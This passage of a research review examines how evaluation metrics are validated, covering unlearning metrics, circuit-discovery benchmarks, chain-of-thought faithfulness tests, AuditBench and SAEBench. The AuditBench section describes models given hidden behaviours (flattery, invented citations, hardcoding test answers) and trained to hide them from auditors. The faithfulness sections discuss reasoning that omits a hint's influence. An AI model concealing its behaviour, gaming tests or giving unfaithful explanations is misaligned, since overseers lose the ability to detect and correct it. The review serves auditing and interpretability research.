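| LOSS | 0.767 | 0.902 | 0.935 | 0.519 |
| ZLib | 0.737 | 0.867 | 0.938 | 0.487 |
| Fisher information | 0.716 | 0.712 | 0.583 | 0.946 |
| Min-K++, relative to retain model | 0.686 | 0.799 | 0.643 | 0.566 |
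| Min-K++ | 0.677 | 0.816 | 0.883 | 0.431 |
| Truth Ratio | 0.542 | 0.947 | 0.996 | 0.234 |
| ROUGE | 0.456 | 0.722 | 0.934 | 0.203 |
| Jailbreak ROUGE | 0.438 | 0.757 | 0.971 | 0.183 |
| Paraphrased ROUGE | 0.209 | 0.832 | 0.951 | 0.064 |
| CKA | 0.051 | 0.648 | 0.997 | 0.013 |

The two best metrics and the worst one all use data from inside the model, so using such data is not enough to make a metric good. CKA (centered kernel alignment) compares the overall geometry of two models' hidden states. Unlearning can change that geometry without removing a fact, and a single pass of relearning changes it a lot. Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the weights are to particular data, also separates the pools poorly.

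Extraction Strength came third but was still the best of the twelve metrics that *OpenUnlearning* had tested. Truth Ratio again separated the pools very well, but its relearning score of 0.234 pulled its overall score down to 0.542.

### The multimodal study

Chen and colleagues tested thirteen metrics on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. Their dataset, MLLMU-Bench, pairs pictures of people with questions about those people. Their pools closely follow the original design.

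BLEU came first overall with 0.950. This machine translation metric counts how many short runs of words in a model's answer also occur in the correct answer. ROUGE-L, the version of ROUGE based on word order, came second with 0.921. The KS-Test, which compares a model's Truth Ratios with those of a retain model, separated the pools best, with an AUC of 0.991, but lower robustness left it with 0.888 overall. Fill-in-the-blank and multiple-choice accuracy barely separated the pools, with AUCs of 0.626 and 0.604.

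These results are difficult to interpret because the models seem to have learned few of the facts. In the same study's comparison of unlearning methods, the model trained on the forget set filled in 13.5% of the blanks correctly, against 12.5% for the retain model. On new multiple-choice questions about the same people, the retain model did better, 40.4% to 27.4%. The study also combines several metrics into a forgetting score from 0 to 1, on which the model that had not gone through unlearning scored 0.687 and the retain model scored 0.696.

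If the models in the positive pool learned as little as those in the negative pool, a metric that can't distinguish the pools may be measuring correctly. Training did have some effect, since the average probability of a correct answer was 0.499 for the trained model and 0.254 for the retain model. But the models may have learned the phrasing of the answers more than the facts, which would favor BLEU. The negative pool should limit that advantage because it includes models trained on wrong answers with similar phrasing.

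*POPS* (2026) reports higher starting scores on the same benchmark. Before unlearning, its model had a fill-in-the-blank accuracy of 25.7% and a ROUGE-L of 0.516, compared with a ROUGE-L of 0.242 for Chen and colleagues' trained model. After unlearning by gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the forget-set answers less likely, fill-in-the-blank accuracy fell by 44% of its starting value, ROUGE-L by 25% and multiple-choice accuracy by only 8%. Guessing gets 25% on the multiple-choice questions, which leaves that metric little room to fall. A large fall doesn't prove that a metric tracks knowledge, because the unlearned model could be damaged. But fill-in-the-blank accuracy was the most responsive metric in *POPS* and nearly the worst at separating the pools in Chen and colleagues' study, so its poor AUC may be due more to the pools than to the metric.

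### Separating the causes

Seven metrics appear in all three studies. This table gives their overall scores, with metric faithfulness in parentheses.

| Metric | *OpenUnlearning* | Lee and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Ratio | 0.73 (0.95) | 0.542 (0.947) | 0.896 (0.814) |
| Probability | 0.72 (0.82) | 0.786 (0.816) | 0.887 (0.924) |
| ZLib | 0.71 (0.92) | 0.737 (0.867) | 0.793 (0.826) |
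| ROUGE | 0.70 (0.79) | 0.456 (0.722) | 0.921 (0.870) |
| Min-K | 0.67 (0.93) | 0.774 (0.907) | 0.755 (0.816) |
| LOSS | 0.66 (0.93) | 0.767 (0.902) | 0.817 (0.813) |
| Min-K++ | 0.61 (0.81) | 0.677 (0.816) | 0.493 (0.586) |

The first two studies use the same base model, dataset and recipe for the pools, and they disagree mostly on robustness. Over the twelve metrics that both tested, the Spearman correlation between their rankings is 0.97 for faithfulness but only 0.47 for robustness.

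The change in scoring rule can't by itself explain the biggest changes in the quantization scores. Algebra shows that if a metric averages q under the original rule, the symmetric rule can give the same models an average of at most 2q/(1 + q). LOSS scored 0.48 in *OpenUnlearning*, so changing the rule could have raised its score to at most 0.65, but Lee and colleagues report 0.935.

The studies also tested different **unlearned models**, which probably explains much of the remaining difference in their results. *OpenUnlearning* limited its quantization test to models unlearned at a low learning rate, 0.00001. Two-thirds of the 150 models in the later study were unlearned at higher rates, at which quantization restores less of the removed knowledge. The same metric would therefore look more stable on those models.

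The drop in relearning scores, from 0.48 to 0.20 for ROUGE and from 0.43 to 0.23 for Truth Ratio, is harder to explain. Lee and colleagues attribute ROUGE's low score to unlearned models recovering far faster than the retain model. The symmetric rule penalizes fast recovery less than the original did, so if they are right, the new rule should have raised the score, and the drop must come from the models. But some unlearned models may have recovered more slowly than the retain model, which only the new rule penalizes. The published averages don't show how much the faster and slower models each contributed.

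The averages also don't settle whether the Depth Score would have won under the original rule. If all of the Depth Score's changes were rises of equal size and all of Extraction Strength's were falls, Extraction Strength would score higher, at roughly 0.94 to 0.92. That extreme is unlikely, and anyone with the scores from before and after each test could check by applying both rules to the same 150 models. This seems worth doing because the same paper introduced both the winning metric and the new rule.

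Chen and colleagues kept one-sided rules, but they used a forgetting scale for quantization, which moves scores much closer to 1 when knowledge scores are low. In their comparison of methods, one model's ROUGE-L was 0.242 before unlearning and 0.155 after. If quantization completely undid that unlearning, ROUGE-L's quantization score would be 0.155/0.242, or 0.64, on the knowledge scale. On the forgetting scale, where each value is one minus ROUGE-L, it would be 0.758/0.845, or 0.90. ROUGE-L's reported quantization score of 0.992 is therefore much less impressive than it looks, and BLEU's 0.998 may be inflated in the same way.

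The choice of scale doesn't affect the relearning test, because it uses differences between scores. ROUGE-L scored 0.964 on this test, compared with 0.48 for ROUGE in the original study, probably because the models had learned so little about the forget set. An unlearned model with almost no hidden knowledge wouldn't relearn the forget set faster than a retain model.

**The dataset** could also change which metric wins. *OpenUnlearning* warns that metrics may not transfer between datasets. ROUGE can reward standard phrasing in TOFU's answers, which are long sentences, but not in the one-word answers of some other benchmarks.

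Studies also use **different versions of a metric** under the same name. Lee and colleagues calculate Min-K from the least probable 40% of tokens, while Chen and colleagues use 20% by default. Truth Ratio depends on which wrong answers it compares with the right one, and the multimodal study had GPT-4o-mini write new ones. Small choices like these may explain why Exact Memorization's AUC was 0.90 in *OpenUnlearning* and 0.82 in the second study, since the robustness rule doesn't affect AUC and both studies used the same recipe for their pools. That gap of 0.08 is larger than the Depth Score's lead over Truth Ratio, which was only 0.024 in AUC. The lead is more reliable than a comparison across studies because both metrics were scored on the same pools, but it is small enough that it could still depend on details of the setup.

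The multimodal study changed the base model, input type, dataset, metric versions and quantization scale all at once, so we can't tell how much each change contributed to the difference in rankings. Its overall ranking of the seven shared metrics correlates at 0.64 with the original study's, but the faithfulness rankings correlate at −0.32. The overall rankings are therefore similar for different reasons, which makes the 0.64 only limited confirmation of the original results.

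### Using a winning metric elsewhere

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) overstates what *OpenUnlearning* found. It cites the study as showing that no single metric is both faithful and robust, and gives this as a reason to report several. Reporting several metrics is sensible, but the study's top-ranked metric, Extraction Strength, did well on both criteria.

Extraction Strength has done well repeatedly on TOFU, and its success under two different scoring rules counts in its favor. But these results don't show that it would work on another dataset, and Chen and colleagues didn't include Extraction Strength in their study. The opposite generalization, that it is the right metric for unlearning, is therefore just as hard to defend. The Depth Score's lead comes from a single study of a 1-billion-parameter model.

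When choosing a metric for a new setting, the reason for a past result is often a better guide than the ranking. ROUGE does badly on TOFU because a model can match most of an answer without knowing the fact, and a developer can check whether another dataset has the same problem. The logit lens can miss knowledge when unlearning shifts a model's hidden states, which could happen in any model with layers. BLEU ranked first, but there is no similar explanation for why, so its rank gives little reason to prefer it elsewhere.

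Generalizing from these tests to hazardous knowledge would be a particularly large step. The Depth Score needs a short, clearly marked fact, such as a name or a genre, and Lee and colleagues leave open how to extend it to long answers or multi-step reasoning. Knowledge of how to grow a virus is closer to those harder cases. The score would also need a retain model, which almost nobody has for knowledge from pretraining. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could stand in for one, and would be a good test of both the Depth Score and Extraction Strength.

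Developers who want to use a winning metric on a new kind of model or data should retest it there, even if only on a small pool of models trained with and without the target facts. Before computing any AUC, they should confirm that the models trained with those facts (the positive pool) can answer the questions.

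## Models built or edited so that the right explanation is known

Researchers can test an unlearning metric by controlling which facts a model trains on. Testing a metric for *explanation faithfulness*, which is how closely an explanation reflects what the model computed, requires knowing what the model computed, and the training data isn't enough to determine that. Two copies of a model can give the same answer for different reasons, so researchers can't check the metric unless they know the reason for each copy's answer.

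Researchers have tried to set the cause of a model's behavior in advance, so that they know the right explanation. Some force a network to run a chosen program, some edit the facts a model reasons from, and others give a model a hidden behavior and test whether anyone can find it.

### Networks that run a chosen program

A *circuit* is a subset of a model's components and connections that is thought to carry out one task. The components are usually attention heads, which move information between words, and MLP layers, which process each word separately. Researchers test a proposed circuit by ablating everything outside it (overwriting those activations with uninformative values) and checking whether the model can still do the task. A circuit can pass this test without being the one the model normally uses.

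Tracr, a tool from 2023, compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, the standard design for language models. One such program reads a string of letters and outputs, at each position, the share of letters so far that are "x". For "xax" it outputs 1, 1/2 and 2/3. Because the compiler sets every weight, anyone can work out the true circuit from the program.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out that compiled networks look very different from trained ones because most of their weights and activations are zero, so a method tuned to find circuits in them might not work on trained networks. Their benchmark, InterpBench, contains 86 small transformers that were trained to implement known circuits and look more like ordinary networks. Of these, 85 implement compiled programs, and the other implements a simplified version of a circuit that researchers had earlier proposed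 for GPT-2, a 2019 language model.

The training method relies on *interchange interventions*. Take two inputs, a base b and a source s. Run the network on b, but give one component V the value it would have on s. Write the resulting output as I(network, b, s, V). If H is the compiled network and L is the network in training, the first loss is

L_match = Σ Loss(I(H, b, s, V), I(L, b, s, Π(V)))

where Π(V) is the part of L that the researchers have assigned to play the role of V. The loss is low when swapping a component in L has the same effect as swapping its counterpart in H.

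This loss alone doesn't stop unassigned components from affecting the output. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2 and the network adds up three components. The assigned one computes 3x + 2, and two spare ones compute x and −x. The spare components cancel, so the output is always right, and swapping in the assigned component's value from another input also has the right effect. But if the input is x = 1 and someone swaps in the first spare component's value for x = 4, the output becomes 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 instead of 5, so the assigned component isn't the whole circuit.

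Gupta and colleagues close the loophole with a strictness loss:

L_strict = Σ Loss(y_b, I(L, b, s, W))

Here W is a component outside the circuit and y_b is the correct output for the base. The strictness loss penalizes the network whenever swapping W changes the answer. A third loss penalizes wrong answers without any intervention. Training continued until the network passed every check of both kinds of swap on the validation data. Without the strictness loss, components outside the circuit often affected the output.

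The resulting networks look more natural than compiled ones. In the layer that Gupta and colleagues plotted, the weights have nearly the same distribution as those of a normally trained network. A circuit-discovery method also gives results closer to those for normally trained networks than it does on compiled ones. However, the resulting networks are still tiny, and each performs only one task. They therefore have too few internal concepts for a fair test of sparse autoencoders, so researchers use synthetic sets of known features instead.

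Gupta and colleagues used the known circuits in 16 of the networks to compare five discovery methods. They scored each method by AUC, here the chance that it ranks a connection in the circuit above one outside it. ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) removes connections one at a time to find which ones matter. It clearly beat (p ≈ 0.0004) Subnetwork Probing, which learns a mask over the components. If one picks a network at random for each method, ACDC has about a 74% chance of having the higher AUC. An earlier comparison, which relied partly on circuits people had found by hand, showed no clear difference between the two.

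Some of that gap may come from the scoring, because the original version of Subnetwork Probing ranks components while the AUC is calculated over connections. But ACDC also beat a version that masks connections. ACDC did not differ significantly from edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, which estimates each connection's effect from how sensitive the output is to small changes, averaged over several points. Gupta and colleagues conclude that this method is as good as ACDC, which is too strong a conclusion to draw from a non-significant difference across 16 networks. By the same test, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients also did not differ significantly from the connection-masking version of Subnetwork Probing, which ACDC had beaten.

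The training method may also have influenced the ranking. Gupta and colleagues found that their networks have very small gradients, possibly because training continued until the networks passed every check. Subnetwork Probing and plain edge attribution patching both depend on gradients, and both did worse than ACDC. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients still worked, so small gradients don't make every gradient-based method fail. Gupta and colleagues call the benchmark a worst-case analysis because, they argue, a method that fails on these simple networks won't give faithful results on large ones. But that doesn't follow if the method fails because of how the benchmark's networks were trained.

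### How the ablation changes the true circuit

Even a compiled program does not fully determine the right circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) shows this with the program that counts x's. One connection in the compiled network carries information from the input to a later attention head, which uses only the position of each letter. If a researcher ablates the connection by substituting its value from another string, the output doesn't change, because the positions are the same in every string, and the connection seems unnecessary. If the researcher sets the connection to zero instead, the head loses the positions and the output is wrong.

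An earlier benchmark defined the true circuit by zeroing parts of the model, but tested discovery methods that substitute values from other inputs. The methods appeared to miss part of the circuit. When Miller and colleagues also used substitution to define the true circuit, and applied all the methods to connections, all three recovered it perfectly. Both definitions are valid, and the choice between them depends on whether working out the positions counts as part of the task.

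InterpBench has the same limitation. Its networks are trained on substituted values, and their circuits hold up when researchers replace activations with averages. When researchers set activations to zero instead, components outside the circuit also affect the output. Many researchers consider zeroing unreliable because it can push a network into states it never normally reaches, but the result still means that the known circuit fully explains the output only under some ablations.

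For circuits in trained models, the choice matters even more. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", GPT-2 should continue with "Mary". The usual score for a circuit that does this is

recovered = (circuit's score for Mary − circuit's score for John) / (full model's score for Mary − full model's score for John) × 100%

The researchers who proposed the circuit in 2023 reported 87% after ablating whole components, at certain word positions, using average values. Miller and colleagues ablated individual connections instead, which matches the proposed circuit more closely, and the median rose well above 100%. Ablating at every word position consistently lowered the scores. Miller and colleagues list six such choices, and no two of the seven earlier studies they reviewed made all six the same way.

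The score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the full model's score differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2/2.5, or 80%. Dividing prompt by prompt gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%. Miller and colleagues found that averaging the percentages gave substantially higher scores on the real circuit. An average near 100% can also hide prompts on which the circuit's score difference is far too small or far too large, and on this circuit the percentages varied widely from prompt to prompt.

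### Same answer, different reason

Many explanations are ordinary sentences, which a model can write before answering, as a *chain of thought*, or afterwards, to justify the answer. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) tests metrics for such explanations by changing the information stored in the model.

One example asks whether Paris is the capital of France. They edit one copy of a model so that Berlin is the capital, and another so that London is. Both should answer "No". For the first copy, "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is the true explanation and the London version is false, although both support the same answer. A good metric should therefore give the Berlin explanation a higher score on that copy. *Causal diagnosticity* is the share of pairs in which this happens:

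D = (1/n) Σ 1[F(true explanation) > F(false explanation)]

F is the metric's score on the edited model, n is the number of pairs, and the bracket equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. This resembles the AUC used for unlearning metrics, except that each comparison is between two explanations of one model's answer.

Most of the metrics for chains of thought damage the chain. Early Answering cuts it short, Filler Tokens replaces it with dots, and Adding Mistakes inserts an error. In all three, a large drop in the model's confidence in its answer counts as a sign that the model was relying on the chain. Paraphrasing rewords the chain, which should leave the answer unchanged. CC-SHAP compares which input words influence the answer with which ones influence the explanation, without changing the chain.

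Zaman and Srivastava ran four tasks on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B: simple facts, analogies, counting objects in a category, and questions that need several steps of reasoning. Each cell gives the result for Qwen and then Gemma.

| Metric | Facts | Analogies | Counting | Several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Answering | 0.752 / 0.416 | 0.501 / 0.300 | 0.468 / 0.286 | 0.490 / 0.465 |
| Filler Tokens | 0.824 / 0.280 | 0.554 / 0.551 | 0.432 / 0.266 | 0.515 / 0.470 |
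| Adding Mistakes | 0.493 / 0.405 | 0.580 / 0.599 | 0.579 / 0.417 | 0.440 / 0.550 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.561 / 0.563 | 0.561 / 0.509 | 0.609 / 0.581 | 0.510 / 0.535 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.318 / 0.939 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.490 / 0.540 |

Only Paraphrasing scores above 0.5 in all eight cases, and the difference is statistically significant in five. Its best score is 0.609, so even then it ranks about four in ten pairs wrongly. No metric significantly beats chance on multi-step questions. Filler Tokens is the best metric for simple facts on Qwen but the worst on Gemma, where it scores the false explanation at least as high as the true one 72% of the time, so a developer who validated it only on Qwen would learn little about how it behaves on another model.

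Two metrics for explanations written after the answer did far worse. Counterfactual Edits scored 0.000 throughout, and Simulatability never exceeded 0.077. These scores are far below what guessing would give, largely because the formula counts every tie as a failure. Ties are common because both metrics give only a few possible scores, so the two explanations often score the same. Suppose a metric ranks 8% of pairs correctly and 2% wrongly, and ties on the rest. Its diagnosticity is 0.08, but it would be 0.53 if ties got half credit, as in AUC.

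Ties also complicate the study's finding that metrics work better with continuous scores than with yes-or-no ones. On simple facts, Filler Tokens scored 0.008 in its yes-or-no version and 0.824 in its continuous one. Continuous scores are useful because they separate more pairs, but the comparison doesn't show how often the yes-or-no version was wrong.

The test also assumes that the edit worked. In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava edited a model by putting the new fact in its prompt, and they wrote the explanations themselves. To check the edits, they measured how often the model gave the true explanation a higher probability than the false one. It did so nearly always for simple facts but less than half the time for analogies.

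Another problem with the analogies is that the true explanation always has the "city" wording. For "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to", one explanation uses capitals and the other uses cities. Both are true for an unaltered model, so only a model with altered capitals provides a usable test, and that model can reason only from cities. A metric could therefore do very well or very badly just because it happens to score the "city" wording higher or lower. This could explain how CC-SHAP got 0.939 on one model and 0.318 on the other. Researchers can remove this bias in the Berlin and London example by swapping the roles of the two explanations.

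### Checking chain-of-thought metrics in ordinary models

Researchers can learn part of the reason for a model's answer without editing the model, by putting a misleading hint in the prompt. If the model changes its answer when the prompt suggests a different one, the hint caused the change, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) used this to check their own metrics in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*. They selected difficult science questions on which a hint had changed the answer, and had four language models judge whether the chain acknowledged the hint's influence. Qwen3-8B's chains did so 89.4% of the time and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B's 54.3%, so a good metric should rate Qwen's chains as more faithful.

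One of the metrics, KL-Nec, measures whether the answer needs the chain:

KL-Nec = D_KL(p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | P))

P is the prompt, C the chain and A the answer. The formula compares the probabilities the model gives each answer when the chain is visible and when it is hidden. D_KL, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, is zero when they match. A larger value should mean the model depends more on its chain.

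KL-Nec separated the two models with high statistical significance, but in the wrong direction. Hiding the chain had less effect on Qwen, the model that more often admitted to using the hint. Without an external criterion, the significant result would have looked like a success. Jia and colleagues conclude that the metric is biased and unreliable by itself. One possible reason is that the hint remains in the prompt when the chain is hidden, so a model could still give the hinted answer even if its chain had described the hint's influence honestly.

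A related metric, KL-DE, hides the prompt, rather than the chain, from the answer. In a model trained to repair code, its value depended heavily on how certain the model was of its answer, but didn't consistently rise or fall with certainty. Jia and colleagues therefore prefer gradient-based metrics, which add up the answer's sensitivity to each token and calculate the share that falls on the chain or on the prompt. These metrics ranked Qwen and DeepSeek correctly.

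With only two models, though, a metric unrelated to faithfulness would have a 50% chance of ranking them correctly. The two gradient metrics also measure nearly the same thing, since a larger share for the chain usually leaves a smaller one for the prompt. Both also depend on the chain's length. If the answer were equally sensitive to every token, and the prompt and answer took up 110 tokens, a 390-token chain would get a share of 0.78 and an 890-token chain would get 0.89. Scoring several models with chains of similar length would be a much better test.

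*FaithMATE*, a framework by Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, involves no known reasons at all. It tests whether training a model to do better on one metric also improves its scores on others. For each question, the researchers sample several chains, score them with one metric, and train the model toward the highest-scoring chain, in some runs also away from the lowest. The transfer from metric i to metric j is

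δ(i, j) = f_j(chains after training on i) − f_j(chains before)

The experiment used three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions. It tested the five metrics in the table above and a "parametric" metric, which makes the model unlearn the knowledge in one step of the chain at a time and counts the steps for which this changes the answer.

Training on one of the four metrics that alter the chain improved another of the four in 45 of 72 cases on one dataset and 51 of 72 on the other. Chance alone would give about 36 on each. Training on the parametric metric improved the other metrics more consistently, in 47 of 55 cases, so Sun and colleagues recommend it as a training target. But the metric depends on unlearning one piece of knowledge cleanly, and unlearning often damages much else, so an answer can change because the model has become worse at the whole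 subject.

Sun and colleagues also suggest that Adding Mistakes and Paraphrasing may be in tension, because training on Adding Mistakes lowered the Paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 cases. If each case were a coin flip, eight or more declines would happen about one time in five, and this was the most lopsided pair they found. Another of their experiments gives more support to the idea that metrics can be in tension. When they combined the weight changes from Early Answering training and Filler Tokens training in one model, the Early Answering score rose from 0.121 to 0.376 and the Filler Tokens score from 0.155 to 0.380. But the score on Paraphrasing, the metric with the steadiest record in the Berlin and London test, moved further from its ideal of zero, from −0.022 to −0.040.

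Early Answering and Filler Tokens both remove some or all of the chain of thought, so it isn't surprising that they improve together. Sun's thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), describes FaithMATE as a way to examine the reliability of existing metrics. The FaithMATE paper says more narrowly that it measures how far the metrics agree under training and does not verify that they are valid. The narrower description is right, because the experiment doesn't establish why any model gave its answers.

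### Planted behaviours

Auditors often have to find out what, if anything, a model is doing wrong, without an explanation to check. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) introduces 56 models for testing the tools that auditors use. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

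All 56 models start from Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers taught half of them the behaviour with example conversations, and the other half with 40,000 invented documents that describe the model behaving that way. Many of these models confessed when asked, so the researchers then trained them to hide the behaviour. The weaker version of this training used conversations with the confessions edited out, and the stronger version also penalized confessions. Each behaviour has four models, one for each combination of teaching method and version of the secrecy training.

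The auditor is an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It questions the suspect model, uses any extra tool it has, and ends with ten guesses. It succeeds if another model judges any of the ten to be right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each of 13 tool set-ups. With only ordinary chat, it succeeded 35.5% of the time.

The best tools used a helper model to write many varied prompts and returned all the suspect's responses together. Success rose to 58.0% with *text completion*, in which the suspect continues raw text outside any conversation. It was 53.2% when the suspect wrote the user's side of the conversation, and 51.6% when the tool supplied the first words of the suspect's reply. When the agent operated the same three tools without the helper, none of them improved on chat.

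Tools for inspecting the model's internals helped less. On models with document training and the weaker secrecy training, the agent averaged 46.9% success with these tools, compared with 40.2% with chat. On models with the stronger secrecy training, the tools made the agent slightly less successful. Steering the model's activations toward honesty lowered overall success to 22.3%, because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent pursued those.

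Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent. In one test, a model saw only a tool's output and made ten guesses about the behaviour. In another, a model that already knew the behaviour judged whether at least a tenth of the outputs were strong evidence for it. Some tools that did well alone did not help the agent, which the researchers call the *tool-to-agent gap*. In two-thirds of the runs where the agent had text completion without the helper, it never used the tool. In another case, the model being tested cheated by hardcoding answers to test cases. A sparse autoencoder picked up a concept for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent went on to ask general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating.

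The second standalone test is especially easy to pass, because recognizing evidence for a known behaviour is much easier than thinking of the behaviour. It is a reasonable way to discard tools whose output contains nothing useful, but a test with the intended user, whether an agent or a person, is better for choosing a tool. The size of the gap probably depends on the agent, and one stronger than Haiku 4.5 might make better use of the same output.

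The researchers used 12 of the 56 models, all with the weaker secrecy training, to develop the tools, and the reported results seem to include those 12. Some of the tools' advantage on models with that training could therefore come from tuning rather than from the models being easier.

### Whether planted answers resemble natural ones

A planted circuit, fact or behaviour is useful for testing a metric only if finding it is roughly as hard as finding a natural one, and *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) gives reason to doubt that it is. The paper tests whether a circuit performs as well as the full model, whether removing it removes all information about the task, and whether every connection in it is necessary. Two compiled circuits passed all three tests. Of four circuits previously found in trained models, none passed the first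 test, one passed the second and two passed the third. In one of these four, about half of the connections could be removed without any loss.

These failures could mean that the people who found the circuits made mistakes, or that trained models don't contain such tidy circuits. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) provide evidence for the second explanation in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box, and used a standard method to find one circuit for both. On a scale where 1 matches the full model, this circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. But the circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the circuit for boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. The combined circuit had merged two mechanisms, which could not be seen from its high scores.

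A model may also use different mechanisms for variants of a single task. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task, for example with different wording or more people in the sentence. Each variant's circuit worked on the other variant in only 43 pairs. Every InterpBench network has one circuit for its one task, so a method that always returns a single circuit can get full marks there, even though it would give a misleading answer on a natural task with several mechanisms.

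In AuditBench, some behaviours seem easier to find because they were planted. Text completion with the helper succeeded 86.6% of the time on document-trained models with weak secrecy training and 82.6% with strong secrecy training. These models learned their behaviour from raw text, and the tool has them produce raw text, so it may be recovering the training documents more than detecting the behaviour. The tool's overall success rate was 58.0%, which implies a rate of about 31% on models trained with conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that narrow training of this kind changes a small and readable part of a model's activations. An unwanted behaviour that emerges gradually over a long training run may leave no such trace.

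Planted flaws can also be harder to find than natural ones. AuditBench trains its models to withstand questioning, which a model with a natural flaw may not do. On models trained on conversations and given the strong secrecy training, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. If real flaws are easier to bring out than these, the benchmark's results understate how well the tools work. Nobody knows which of AuditBench's four kinds of model is closest to a future dangerous one.

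Building the test models in different ways is the best available check. If a tool works on both document-trained and conversation-trained models, its success is less likely to come from a quirk of either training method. Benchmarks should report results for each method separately, because an average depends on how many models of each kind the researchers built. An auditor who suspects that a model picked up a habit from example conversations should expect text completion to give a result closer to 31% than to 58%.

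Natural flaws with a known cause would provide a more direct check. If a developer traces a model's flaw to a particular batch of training data, auditors who haven't been told about it can try their tools on that model. There would be few such cases, but even a few could show whether the tools rank in the same order as they do on planted behaviours. AuditBench can't use its own models' natural flaws for this check. Its models still have Llama's original quirks, and an agent that uses all ten guesses on those real problems fails the audit.

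## Testing sparse autoencoder benchmarks for noise and validity

Auditors who look inside a model often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a tool meant to list the concepts active in the model as it processes text. Nobody has the true list for a real language model, so developers use indirect scores to compare SAEs, and many take those scores from a benchmark called SAEBench. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026), Chanin tested these scores by rerunning them on an unchanged SAE, tracking them through training, and comparing them with the known truth on synthetic data. Chanin also co-wrote SAEBench, so he was partly checking his own work.

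### What an SAE does

The activation for one token at one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, is a list of 2,304 numbers. The usual theory is that each concept is a direction in this space, and that the model fits in far more concepts than it has numbers by letting the directions overlap slightly. An SAE tries to recover the directions. In the basic version, as Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, describe it, an encoder turns the activation x into a much longer list h, and a decoder rebuilds x from h:

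h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The entries of h are the SAE's *latents*, and training tries to minimize

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term penalizes errors in the rebuilt activation, and the second penalizes heavy use of the latents. If training goes well, a few dozen latents are active on each token and each represents one concept. Newer designs enforce sparsity differently. A BatchTopK SAE keeps only the strongest latent activations, an average of k per token. A Matryoshka SAE is also trained to rebuild x from only the first part of its list of latents, which pushes general concepts toward the front.

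An SAE can have a small reconstruction error even if its latents don't match concepts. Anything red is also colored, so an SAE that learns "red" and "colored but not red" instead of "red" and "colored" can activate one latent on red things instead of two. That makes it sparser but harder to interpret. SAEBench therefore adds scores based on concepts, and Chanin audited six of them.

**Sparse probing** picks the k latents most related to a labelled concept, such as whether a text is in French, and measures how accurately a simple classifier detects the concept from those latents alone. **sae-probes** does the same with 113 datasets instead of 5 and tunes the classifier more carefully. **Autointerp** has one language model describe what activates a latent and another use the description to predict which new texts will activate it.

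**RAVEL** copies some latents from one word to another to change one fact in the model's output without changing others. For example, the goal might be to make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. The *cause* score measures whether the intended fact changed, *isolation* measures whether the other facts stayed the same, and *disentangle* is the average of the two.

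**Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR)** starts with a classifier that learned to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so it relies partly on gender. The test sets the N latents most associated with gender to zero and measures accuracy on people of both genders in both jobs:

SCR = (A_after − A_before) / (A_clean − A_before)

A_clean is the accuracy of a classifier trained on profession directly. If accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.74 and the clean classifier gets 0.95, SCR is 0.14/0.35, or 0.40.

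**Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP)** trains one classifier for each of several professions, then zeroes the N latents that most affect one classifier. The score is that classifier's drop in accuracy minus the average drop for the others. If the accountant classifier's accuracy drops by 0.20 and the others drop by an average of 0.02, the TPP score is 0.18.

Both scores depend heavily on N. Karvonen and colleagues use N = 20 for their main result, while Chanin treats N = 10 as standard.

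### Rerunning a score on the same SAE

Chanin computed each score five times on one public Gemma-2-2B SAE with about 65,000 latents, using a new random seed for each run. The SAE stayed the same, so any variation came from the metric.

| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL disentangle | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
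| Autointerp | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, top-10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| TPP, top-500 | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |
| TPP, top-50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| SCR, top-500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |

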